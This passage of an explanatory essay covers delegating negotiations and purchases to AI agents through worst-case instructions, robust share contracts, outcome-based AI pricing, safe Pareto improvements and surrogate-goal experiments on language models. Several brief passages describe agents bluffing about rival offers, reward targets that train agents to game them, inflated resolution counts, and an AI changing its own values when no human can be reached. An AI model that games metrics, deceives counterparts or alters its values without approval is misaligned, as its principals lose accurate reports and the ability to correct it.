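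Whether a probability is given in words or numbers can also affect a model's choices. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated what probability each of seven models attached to phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", then replaced the numerical probabilities in a set of lotteries with the closest matching phrases. The models' choices became less consistent, and their measured attitudes to risk changed. An agent told to guard against "unlikely" delays may therefore act differently from one told to guard against delays with a 20 percent chance.

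A model's choices can also make it hard to tell which rule it follows. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows that realistic amounts of choice data reveal little about beliefs and values separately, because different combinations explain the same choices. A model that avoids a bet might assign a low probability to winning or a low value to the prize. Helzner applied the paper's method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including choices between urns with uncertain contents. But the method assumes that a model roughly maximizes expected utility, so it can't test for an aversion to unknown odds.

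The models in these studies are much weaker than the best current ones, so a firm should run such tests on the agent it plans to use. The tests should cover bargaining as well as gambles, since a model that picks the safe lottery may still bluff a supplier.

### Who decides what the worst case is

Even a delegate that follows maximin perfectly needs to know which cases to consider. In the pulp negotiation, the pulp is worth 100 and each agent names one final price. If the mill might insist on any price, the firm's worst payoff is 0 whether its agent names 60, 80 or 100, so the order gives the agent no reason to prefer one of these prices to another. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor, but an agent with nobody to ask might stall or choose arbitrarily. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did learning agents more harm than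 good.

The firm can avoid the deadlock by ruling out some cases. If it tells the agent that the mill will insist on 90 at most, the agent names 90, because that guarantees a payoff of 10 and any lower price guarantees nothing. If the firm gives 75 as the limit, the agent names 75, so the firm in effect chooses the price by choosing the worst case. Naming 75 guarantees a payoff of 25 if the firm is right, but there is no deal if the mill insists on 76.

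In the three designs, people make that choice before the agent starts. They set β and the initial probabilities for the pessimistic agent, q and the trusted distribution for the quantilizer, and the list of hypotheses for the infra-Bayesian agent. If the prompt is only "assume the worst", the language model makes the choice and may base it on the conversation. The mill's agent then has a reason to mention a rival buyer who has offered 95, whether or not one exists. A firm that wants a worst-case rule should write down the cases and figures itself and tell its agent not to change them in response to anything the mill's agent writes. It should also name a person for the agent to call if every option looks equally bad.

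## Paying for results and promising results

The packaging firm can also change what its supplier gains from a good result, without changing the agent's orders. Suppose a software vendor offers to renegotiate the firm's freight contracts with an AI agent. The firm knows one method the vendor could use, which is to run a strong model through several rounds of offers with every carrier. That would save the firm £100,000 on average and cost the vendor £16,000. The vendor may also have cheaper methods unknown to the firm. The firm can see how much it saves, but not which method the vendor uses.

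*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) examines how to pay a delegate in this position. The delegate knows all its options and picks the most profitable one. The principal knows some of them, has no probabilities for what else might exist, and judges each payment scheme by the lowest expected payoff it could lead to. Payments can't be negative, so the vendor never owes the firm money.

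### A share of the savings

Suppose the firm pays the vendor a share s of whatever it saves. With the known method, the vendor expects to earn 100s − 16. A different method that saves y on average and costs the vendor c earns it sy − c, so the vendor will choose that method only if sy − c is at least 100s − 16. Since c can't be less than 0, y must be at least 100 − 16/s. The firm keeps the rest of the savings, so it expects at least

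(1 − s)(100 − 16/s).

| Share paid | Vendor earns at least | Savings at least | Firm keeps at least | Firm keeps with the known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 73.3 | 29.3 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 80 | 16 | 20 |

The guarantee peaks at 36, when the share is 0.4. With a share of 0.2, the vendor earns so little from the known method that a free method saving only 20 would earn it just as much. With a share of 0.8, the savings are at least 80, but the firm gives most of them to the vendor. In general, if the known method saves y and costs c, the best share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)², which here is (10 − 4)² = 36.

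The firm doesn't need exact figures for this. If the known method saves more than 100 or costs the vendor less than 16, a share of 0.4 still guarantees at least 36.

### Why a share beats a bonus

A flat fee guarantees nothing, because the vendor earns the same if it saves the firm nothing. A bonus for reaching a target can also leave the firm with little. Suppose the known method saves 60 or 140 with equal probability, and the firm pays 80 whenever savings reach 100. The vendor's average pay is 40, as with the 40 percent share, and its profit is again 24. But the vendor might also have a free method that saves exactly 100 three times in ten and nothing otherwise. That method would also earn it 24, while the firm would save 30 on average and keep 6.

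Carroll proves that a share can always do at least as well as any other fixed scheme. The proof replaces the scheme with a straight line that never pays the delegate less. In this example, the line is an 80 percent share, which pays 80 for savings of 100. Like the bonus, this share leaves the firm at least 20 for every 80 it pays out. But the vendor's minimum profit rises from 24 to 64, so the firm's guarantee rises from 6 to 16. The firm can then raise its guarantee to 36 by lowering the share to 40 percent.

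The firm knows for certain only how much the vendor can earn from the known method. Paying the vendor a share uses that amount to set a minimum for the firm, because at 40 percent the firm always keeps 1.5 times what it pays.

This protection is expensive if the firm's fears are unfounded. If the vendor's only alternative were to do nothing, a 16 percent share would cover its costs and leave the firm 84. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proves that when a principal knows the setting and there are at least three possible results, even the best share can fall arbitrarily far short of the best scheme.

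The rule that the vendor never pays the firm also matters. Without it, the firm could sell the whole project to the vendor for 84 and let the vendor keep all the savings. The vendor would break even with the known method, and the firm would have its 84 whatever happened.

Carroll's guarantee shrinks if the vendor can profit from a bad result. If a carrier might secretly pay the vendor 9 to accept a poor deal, the best share rises to 50 percent and the guarantee falls to 25. If the bribe could be 84 or more, no share guarantees the firm anything.

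A firm that hires vendors one after another and sees what each one did can learn about the available methods. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) finds that paying a share is still the best policy in this setting.

*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that a principal can improve on any fixed share by drawing the share at random, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. The firm could draw s between 0 and 0.5 with density 1.44/(1 − s), which makes higher shares somewhat more likely, and announce the draw before the vendor starts. The vendor's best profit at share s, V(s), grows with s at a rate equal to the savings the vendor chooses to produce. The firm keeps 1 − s of those savings, which cancels the 1 − s in the density, so its average payoff is at least 1.44 × V(0.5). The known method alone makes V(0.5) at least 34, so the guarantee is 49 instead of 36. As with the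 random caps for a biased manager, the firm has to stick to the draw, even if the share is 5 percent and the vendor does almost no work.

### Imprecise beliefs and imperfect choices

Carroll assumes both sides agree on how likely each method is to produce each result. Dumav and Khan (2018), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, study a principal and a delegate who don't have exact probabilities. The principal knows which actions are available but has only a set of possible probabilities for the results of each. The delegate's set is the same or narrower, and both sides judge a contract by its worst case.

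If the firm pays a bonus for saving 100, the two sides fear different outcomes. The vendor most fears saving 99 and earning nothing, which the firm would welcome. If the firm pays a share of the savings instead, both fear low savings. Dumav and Khan prove that a share is again the best scheme, using the same formula but with the lowest expected savings in the principal's set. If the firm thinks the known method might save only 64 on average, the best share rises from 40 to 50 percent and the guarantee falls from 36 to 16. A firm that knows less therefore has to pay a larger share. Dumav and Khan add that the argument may fail if the principal is better informed, as when an experienced shipper hires a vendor that is new to freight.

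Delegates also make mistakes. Suppose again that the vendor's only alternative is to do nothing, and the firm pays exactly 16 for savings of 100. The vendor then gains nothing by working, so a slight misjudgment could lead it to do nothing, and the firm would get 0 instead of 84. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, let the delegate choose any action whose payoff is within δ of its best, and have the principal plan for the worst of these.

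They prove that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the principal loses at most 2√δ − δ from this compared with hiring a delegate that always chooses perfectly. The repair is to move every payment a fraction √δ of the way toward the full value of the result, which makes the contract more like a share. If δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.19, and the loss comes close to that in some settings with many possible actions. Carroll's share is less fragile in the freight example. If the vendor falls 1 short of its best profit under a 40 percent share, it still earns at least 23, and the firm keeps at least 34.5.

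### An AI model has no use for the money

AI models aren't paid, so Carroll's guarantee applies to the company that supplies the agent, which has costs and wants a profit. The guarantee covers the agent's behavior only as far as the company controls it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, recommend treating agents as if they wanted money, but concede that this is partly "conflating AI agents with their providers." They argue that agents may pick up their providers' priorities by design or in training.

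Their evidence is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort was medium. This is decent evidence that a provider economizes on computing, but a buyer can learn little from it about whether the agent itself would respond to a payment.

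*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's response to a contract as something to measure, because the contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A firm could tell the freight agent that its vendor earns 40 percent of the savings and see no change in how the agent bargains.

The vendor's own choices are easier to influence. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyzes a theoretical supplier that secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens (small units of text) to spend on a task. The buyer pays a share of the answers' value, and more accurate answers are worth more. As the share increases, the supplier spends more tokens, and at a certain threshold it may switch to a stronger model.

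Sreenivas and Larson fitted this to small open-weight models solving math problems. In one pairing, the stronger model cost four times as much per token. The theory predicted that the supplier would switch to it at a share of 37 percent, and a learning algorithm in the supplier's role switched at 41 percent. Their formulas imply that a buyer content with the weaker model should pay about 14 percent for 43 percent accuracy. Paying 37 percent raises accuracy to 70 percent and leaves the buyer better off even after the larger payment. In another pairing, the supplier did not switch at any share, although the stronger model could reach 75 percent accuracy and the weaker one only 50 percent.

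For an AI agent, the closest thing to a payment is the reward that a developer uses in training. If the reward is a share of the savings minus the cost of computing, an agent that maximizes it faces the vendor's problem, and the same inequality limits how badly it can do. If the developer instead rewards reaching a target, training may produce an agent that gambles on barely reaching it. This analogy holds only if the agent comes close to the highest possible reward, even in situations that did not occur in training.

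### Three companies that sell results

Some customer-service software companies charge by result. Intercom, for example, charges for each "outcome" its AI agent Fin delivers, with at most one charge per conversation. Most types of outcome cost $0.99, but identifying a qualified sales lead costs $9.99. If resolving a question saves a shop about $5 in staff time, the $0.99 charge is about one fifth of the saving.

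The usual outcome is a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to the charges, defines this as a conversation in which the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom's system counts the resolutions, though the buyer can look up every conversation it paid for. Intercom does not charge if Fin fails to answer, if a technical error stops it or, in most cases, if the customer asks for a person. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the charge off the bill, even in a later billing period.

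Intercom once charged only for resolutions. It now uses a broader category that, by Intercom's account, also includes cases where Fin does part of the work and then hands the customer to a person, as the buyer has configured it to do. A buyer comparing this year's count with last year's should check that both cover the same kinds of cases.

Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a stricter test in May 2026. The company waits 72 hours after the agent's last answer. If the customer hasn't followed up by then, it uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request. A case counts against the buyer's prepaid allowance only if it passes this test and no human had to finish the job. For a failure, the buyer keeps that part of the allowance but gets no other compensation.

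A price per result protects the buyer only from paying for failures. Some vendors go further and promise a result. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer that has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations can ask for its money back within 90 days. The buyer decides whether it is satisfied, so no one has to measure anything. The refund covers only fees for Fin, up to $1 million, and customers on promotional plans don't qualify. Intercom can refuse a request it considers in bad faith and withdraw the offer at any time.

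Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* depends on a measurement. If the company's agents don't resolve at least half of a new customer's "eligible" conversations on their own within 30 days of going live, the customer can claim back its subscription fees for that period. The definition of "eligible" can decide whether a customer gets a refund. If the agents resolve 450 of a shop's 1,000 conversations but 150 of the failures are ineligible, the shop has no claim, because the rate is 450 out of 850, or 53 percent.

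*The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* promises Intercom's largest customers $1 million, rather than just a refund, if Fin's resolution rate is below 65 percent. It covers only companies in North America and Europe with over 250,000 conversations a month. At the list price, resolving 65 percent of 250,000 conversations would cost about $161,000 a month, so the payment equals roughly six months of fees.

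This clause relaxes the condition in Carroll's model that the delegate never pays the principal. It also brings back the problem with bonuses. If the rate is 64.9 percent near the end of the period, a few extra resolutions are worth $1 million to Intercom, even if they don't help anyone.

### Damage beyond the fee

In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says that the company now carries much of the risk because it earns less if Fin performs badly. But the company carries that risk only on its fees. If Fin wrongly told a customer that a packing film was safe for hot food, a refund would return what the film's seller paid for Fin but would not cover any of the cost of the recall.

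To recover that loss, the seller needs either a warranty under which the vendor pays for damage or an insurance policy that covers the agent's errors. A warranty depends on the vendor's ability to pay, and a young software company may be unable to cover a large recall. Insurance solves this, but the insurer must then forecast the agent's errors, and claims involving last year's model may be of little use for predicting the errors of this year's.

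Who holds the policy also matters. If the vendor insures itself against claims, it has less reason to prevent errors unless the insurer makes it bear part of each loss. If the buyer takes out the policy, the vendor's incentives don't change, and the insurer can still try to recover its money from the vendor. Before relying on either policy, a firm should check whether it covers deals the agent was never authorized to make, since legal responsibility for those is a separate question.

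### When the count goes up and the service gets worse

Carroll's guarantee assumes that the firm pays for the result it wants. Suppose Fin helps 600 of a shop's 1,000 customers, and the other 400 ask for a person. The shop pays for 600 resolutions. If a new version helps only 400 customers, and another 250 give up in frustration and leave, the shop pays for 650 resolutions. Intercom earns $49.50 more even though Fin helps 200 fewer customers.

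Sher's guide confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer. It can also charge when a customer asks for a person but leaves while Fin is collecting details that the buyer has set it to ask for first. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer over, so it earns less when Fin gets better at detecting unhappy customers. Nothing in its terms suggests that the company exploits this, and a buyer that loses customers will eventually cancel. The buyer can also write its own rules for when Fin must hand over.

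Zendesk's test removes the charge for some of these silent failures, but the language model receives only the text. If the agent writes that a refund is on its way and the customer says thanks, the conversation looks resolved even if the money never arrives.

Better measurement costs money, but a buyer doesn't have to check everything. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts in which the buyer uses a cheap first signal to decide whether to pay for a closer look. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a supplier could secretly use any of three models, and the buyer wanted the best one. The buyer could see each answer's length for free, but comparing the answer with a reference was expensive. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for those that compared well. The buyer paid $0.03 for long answers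 without inspecting them. This left the buyer 14 percent better off than paying based on length alone. The calculation uses known probabilities of good and bad answers from each model, which a buyer won't have for a new agent.

The weak point in the freight contract is the word "savings". A vendor can report large savings by switching to carriers that deliver late, or by comparing its deals with list prices that nobody pays. The firm should set the baseline beforehand from its own invoices for the past year, and subtract the cost of late and damaged deliveries before calculating the vendor's share. It should measure the savings itself and hold back part of the payment until the goods have arrived.

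## Two countries that change what their negotiators want

Two principals who each send a delegate to negotiate can agree to change what both delegates want. Sometimes they can do this in a way that leaves neither principal worse off, no matter how the delegates would have negotiated without the change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert that both want to annex because geologists have found oil there. Each parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and Bob in Bobbesia, to decide what to do. The parliaments trust the commissions' judgment more than their own, so the obvious instruction is to make whatever demands are best for the country. But neither parliament can predict what demands the commissions will make.

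Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both send armies to take the desert, they fight a devastating war. If both send only their leaders to claim it, there is no war. If only one country has an army, it invades the other. The table gives the payoffs of this Demand Game, with Aliceland's payoff first.

| Aliceland (rows), Bobbesia (columns) | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
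|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will arm. The four remaining outcomes, in the top left of the table, form a game of Chicken in which war is the crash. (In their 2021 conference paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give war a payoff of −5, which doesn't affect the argument.) In one equilibrium Aliceland gets the desert, in another Bobbesia does, and in a third each commission demands it with probability 1/4. Nobody knows which of these equilibria Alice and Bob will reach, if any.

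The parliaments can avoid war with an instruction that has two parts. Each commission may use only the unarmed options, and it must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were a war, worth −3 to each side. A parliament could do this through pay, by penalizing its commission as heavily for an unarmed clash as it would for a war. The commissions then pursue these payoffs:

| Alice (rows), Bob (columns) | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
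|---|---|---|
| Unarmed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both make unarmed demands, the commissions count it as −3, but each country really gets 1.

Disarmament alone would not be safe. If the commissions used the true payoffs, unarmed demand would be better than unarmed restraint whatever the other side did, so both would demand the desert and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but a country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2.

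### Why neither country can lose

The default outcome is what would happen if each commission pursued its own country's goal as best it could. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as under the default outcome, however the delegates play. Formally, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty for every principal, where Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the revised game, Π gives the outcome of the delegates' play, and u is the principal's own payoff.

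Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the guarantee from two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never play a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game doesn't change how they play the rest.
- Once no dominated actions remain, they play isomorphic games alike.

Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change what anyone prefers. Some games allow several pairings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock can stand for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock. The delegates need to follow only one pairing, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one pairing leaves everyone at least as well off, every pairing does.

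Since Alice and Bob ignore dominated actions, they play the full Demand Game as if it had only the armed options. This smaller game is isomorphic to the revised one, because the payoffs are the same when an armed demand is matched with an unarmed demand and armed restraint with unarmed restraint. So if Alice would have made an armed demand, she now makes an unarmed one, and the same goes for Bob. Each possible default outcome therefore has a known replacement.

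| Default outcome | Countries get | Outcome under the revised instruction | Countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make armed demands | −3, −3 | Both make unarmed demands | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 |

This works even if the commissions are bad at avoiding war. To show that delegates can satisfy both assumptions at once, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each commission has a rulebook. The commission strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page for games with the remaining structure, and follows the instructions there. The guarantee would hold even if the instructions for Chicken were for both sides to demand the desert.

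### Beliefs that contradict each other

The countries could instead agree on a fixed outcome better than the average they expect from the default. If both trusted the equilibrium in which each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, each would expect a payoff of 0.75, so both would accept an agreement to refrain, which gives each 1. But conflicting forecasts can block such a deal, as with the firm and the mill.

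If each parliament is 90 percent sure that its own commission will win the desert and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of war, each expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from the default, so neither will settle for 1. With the revised instruction, each expects 1.9. A parliament that puts the probability of war at p expects to gain 4p from the revision, whatever it believes about who would win. It doesn't have to state p or agree on it with anyone.

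The safety requirement also rules out some deals that most people would call good. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might always end up with 4 for one side and 0 for the other, with each side equally likely to get the 4, for an average of 2. Another pair of actions gives both sides 3 for certain, but switching to it would leave the side that was going to get 4 worse off, so no safe improvement gives both sides 3.

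### Instructions that depend on each other

If Aliceland alone gave the revised instruction, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each parliament therefore tells its negotiator to play the revised game if the other parliament has given this same instruction, and to make an armed demand otherwise.

Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better for each player no matter what the other does, two players can cooperate by submitting programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves.

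In the Demand Game, if Bobbesia submits any other instruction, Alice makes an armed demand and Bobbesia gets at most 0. Bobbesia gets at least 0 in every outcome of the revised game, so it gains nothing by submitting a different instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can support any safe Pareto improvement, provided the default gives each player on average at least as much as it could get if the others acted to minimize its payoff.

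With human delegates, the principals could use employment contracts that refer to each other, or a joint contract that takes effect only when both have signed. With software delegates, they could use smart contracts, which are programs stored on a public blockchain, where anyone can inspect them.

### Changing only one robot's goal

Sometimes only one principal has to change anything. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two owners each deploy a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots are more effective when they work on the same project, but the first owner gains more from Project 2 and the second from Project 1. The robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot can use it as intended or try to steal as much as possible. The second can allow free access or control it tightly, which slows both robots down.

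The first owner is better off if its robot steals, whatever the second robot does, so by default the first robot steals and the second controls access. If the first owner commits its robot not to steal, the second robot can allow free access and both owners are better off.

The first owner also has to adjust its robot's goal. By default, if the second robot is on Project 2, the first gives up 3 by working on Project 1 instead of joining the second. Without the theft, it would give up only 2. The first robot might then bargain differently over which project to choose, which could leave one owner worse off. So the first owner tells it to value each combination of projects as it would have by default.

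| Projects | Default: theft and tight control | No theft and free access |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| First robot on 1, second on 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| First robot on 2, second on 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both on Project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

The second owner's payoffs all rise by exactly 1, so its robot needs no new instruction.

A more ruthless first owner could commit its robot to Project 2 without stealing. The second robot's best reply would be to join it and allow free access, which would give the first owner 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may retaliate instead. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often split the money equally. An owner who expects retaliation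 has good reason to choose a change that leaves the other side no worse off.

### Finding an improvement

An improvement can be hard to find in a large game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists under their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players, so probably no method is fast for every game. The hard part is pairing the actions that survive elimination with other actions in the original game so that no outcome gets worse. If a game has m actions in total and l of them survive, a search takes on the order of mˡ steps. That is a few thousand steps for the Demand Game, which has eight actions and four survivors, and 10⁴⁰ for a game with 100 actions and 20 survivors.

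Comparing games that are already on a list is easier. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who picks which of several games other people will play. Suppose one version of Chicken has an extra, dominated action and another turns every payoff x from the remaining actions into 2x + 4. Linking the two assumptions shows that both players do better in the second version, without assuming who will swerve. Finding the safe improvements is again intractable in general if the person choosing can make arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond. For natural assumptions, including these two, a computer can efficiently find every safe improvement on the list by repeatedly linking them.

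The search also becomes easy if the principals can create new actions. They decide beforehand which real outcome, or lottery over real outcomes, each result will stand for, and then have the delegates play with tokens, which are made-up copies of the actions. The principals then only need to check whether any possible default outcome leaves room for improvement. This check takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the game grows. The packaging firm and the mill would need these token games for their pulp negotiation, because a failed negotiation has no harmless version that their agents could play instead.

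### Something new to lose

The parliaments made their commissions fear an unarmed clash, which does the countries no harm. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed a similar defense against threats, called a surrogate goal. A principal gives a delegate, or an AI system gives its successor, an extra goal so that other parties threaten that goal instead of what the principal values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about a business unless it leaves the local market. The owner could make the business's AI agent care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the ads. A threat to burn the money would cost the competitor the same to carry out and be just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and the competitor burns the money,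 the business is unharmed.

A competitor who is indifferent between the two threats might still choose the ads, so the owner can make the agent slightly more responsive to threats to burn money. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes this with a ratio α. The agent is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as it would be to an equally credible harmful threat that costs the other side α times as much to carry out. With α = 1.1, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a threat to spend $110 on ads. This extra responsiveness also compensates the competitor for the risk that the agent's new goal is a bluff.

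Unlike a vow never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't make the competitor worse off. The owner also doesn't have to work out how strong the competitor's position is, as it would to pay the competitor to go away.

### Would delegates play along?

The guarantee for the two countries depends on Alice and Bob fearing an unarmed clash as much as a war. If they secretly ignore the penalty and act on the true payoffs, both will demand the desert every time and each country will get 1, just as with disarmament alone. A parliament whose commission would have won the desert is then worse off than it would have been by default.

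Labels may matter even to delegates who are trying to obey. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, which can depend on its name or history. A commission might see sending an army as a last resort and sending a leader as routine. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their assumption may not apply where context affects play, and they leave context out of their model.

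The assumption about dominated actions can also fail, for instance if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own, appoint further delegates or play the same game repeatedly, as two purchasing agents that meet every night do. Even a small addition to the game can require another assumption. If Aliceland had a second way of invading that gave the same payoffs against an armed Bobbesia, three of its actions would survive elimination and only two unarmed ones could replace them. The parliaments would then also have to assume that the commissions treat the two kinds of invasion as one.

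Each side also has to know that the other's instruction is real. If Aliceland disarms and Bobbesia secretly doesn't, Aliceland gets −5, which is worse than war. Aliceland can see afterwards whether Bobbesia kept a promise not to send an army. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises like this, whose breach others can detect by watching the game. But Aliceland can't see how much Bob feared an unarmed clash. To check that, it would need to inspect his contract or, if Bob were an AI agent, his instructions and perhaps his training.

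A safe Pareto improvement is also safe only relative to the default. A parliament might prefer some third instruction, or appoint a more aggressive commission because a clash no longer leads to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) give conditions in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* under which each side prefers to take part, but the sides may still disagree about which improvement to adopt.

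### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company pushes a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumors, and in the other it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumors would cost the restaurant. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. They then compared how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before they introduced the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterwards.

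The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on examples that paired money-burning threats with answers to the matching ordinary threats.

Another method used three separate prompts. In the first, the model decided whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one in the second. In the third, which contained only the rewritten scenario, the model decided whether to give in. This keeps the model from taking the threat less seriously, because it decides without any information that the threat is harmless.

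Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, with the three-prompt method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. The three-prompt method largely failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. For example, it shouldn't lead an agent to campaign against art installations that burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and the fine-tuned models' choices changed by about 9 points. With the simple prompt, the change was a little over 5 points if the model reasoned step by step and over 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability,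 apparently because the model refused more of the questions.

The researchers partly created the models' original behavior. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompt until the models gave in to some real threats and mostly ignored pointless ones. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can transfer its response from one kind of threat to another, but not that the original response was sensible.

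Nobody played the competitor in these tests, so it is unknown whether a real one would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse. A business might be able to answer negative ads with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 are also old, and a current model might manage with the simple prompt.

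The three-prompt method is the best choice for a business that wants to try this today, because it needs no training and has the fewest side effects. The business would still have to let the other side inspect the code that runs the prompts, or the other side would have no reason to change its threats.

### Plans to test current models

DiGiovanni wrote the 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflicts between AI systems. The center plans to look for cases where current models recommend commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, or fail to suggest such an improvement where it would clearly help. It will also test whether models can recognize a safe Pareto improvement from a definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and look for relevant information before making a binding commitment.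 It will start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. It then wants to see whether giving models material on the subject improves their behavior.

Sensible rules could block surrogate goals by accident. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming misaligned. If a conflict then made it impossible to reach any human, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if everyone would have wanted it to. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case, but it would need very careful wording because it would let a system change its own values when nobody can be reached.

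DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. Clear failures may appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and the center doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to later ones.

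## Token games, side payments and whether principals would accept them

The parliaments' plan worked only if Alice and Bob feared a harmless clash as much as a war. In a token game, the delegates can keep their principals' true goals, because their choices have real consequences. Each delegate writes a symbol on a piece of paper, and both reveal their symbols simultaneously. Before the delegates choose, the principals bind themselves to carry out specific actions, and in some versions make payments, for each pair of symbols.

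Sauerberg and Oesterheld demonstrate this with Chicken with Concede, a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 always gets at least 1 by swerving, so by default it never concedes. But conceding gives the players a total of 8, while no other outcome gives them more than 6, and the token game uses the extra 2.

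| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the principals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare (5 chances in 12) or both swerve (7 in 12) |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

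Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This only rescales the payoffs, so a delegate that would have dared should choose the token for daring. Neither principal's expected payoff is lower, whatever the default outcome would have been. If each driver dares one time in six, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

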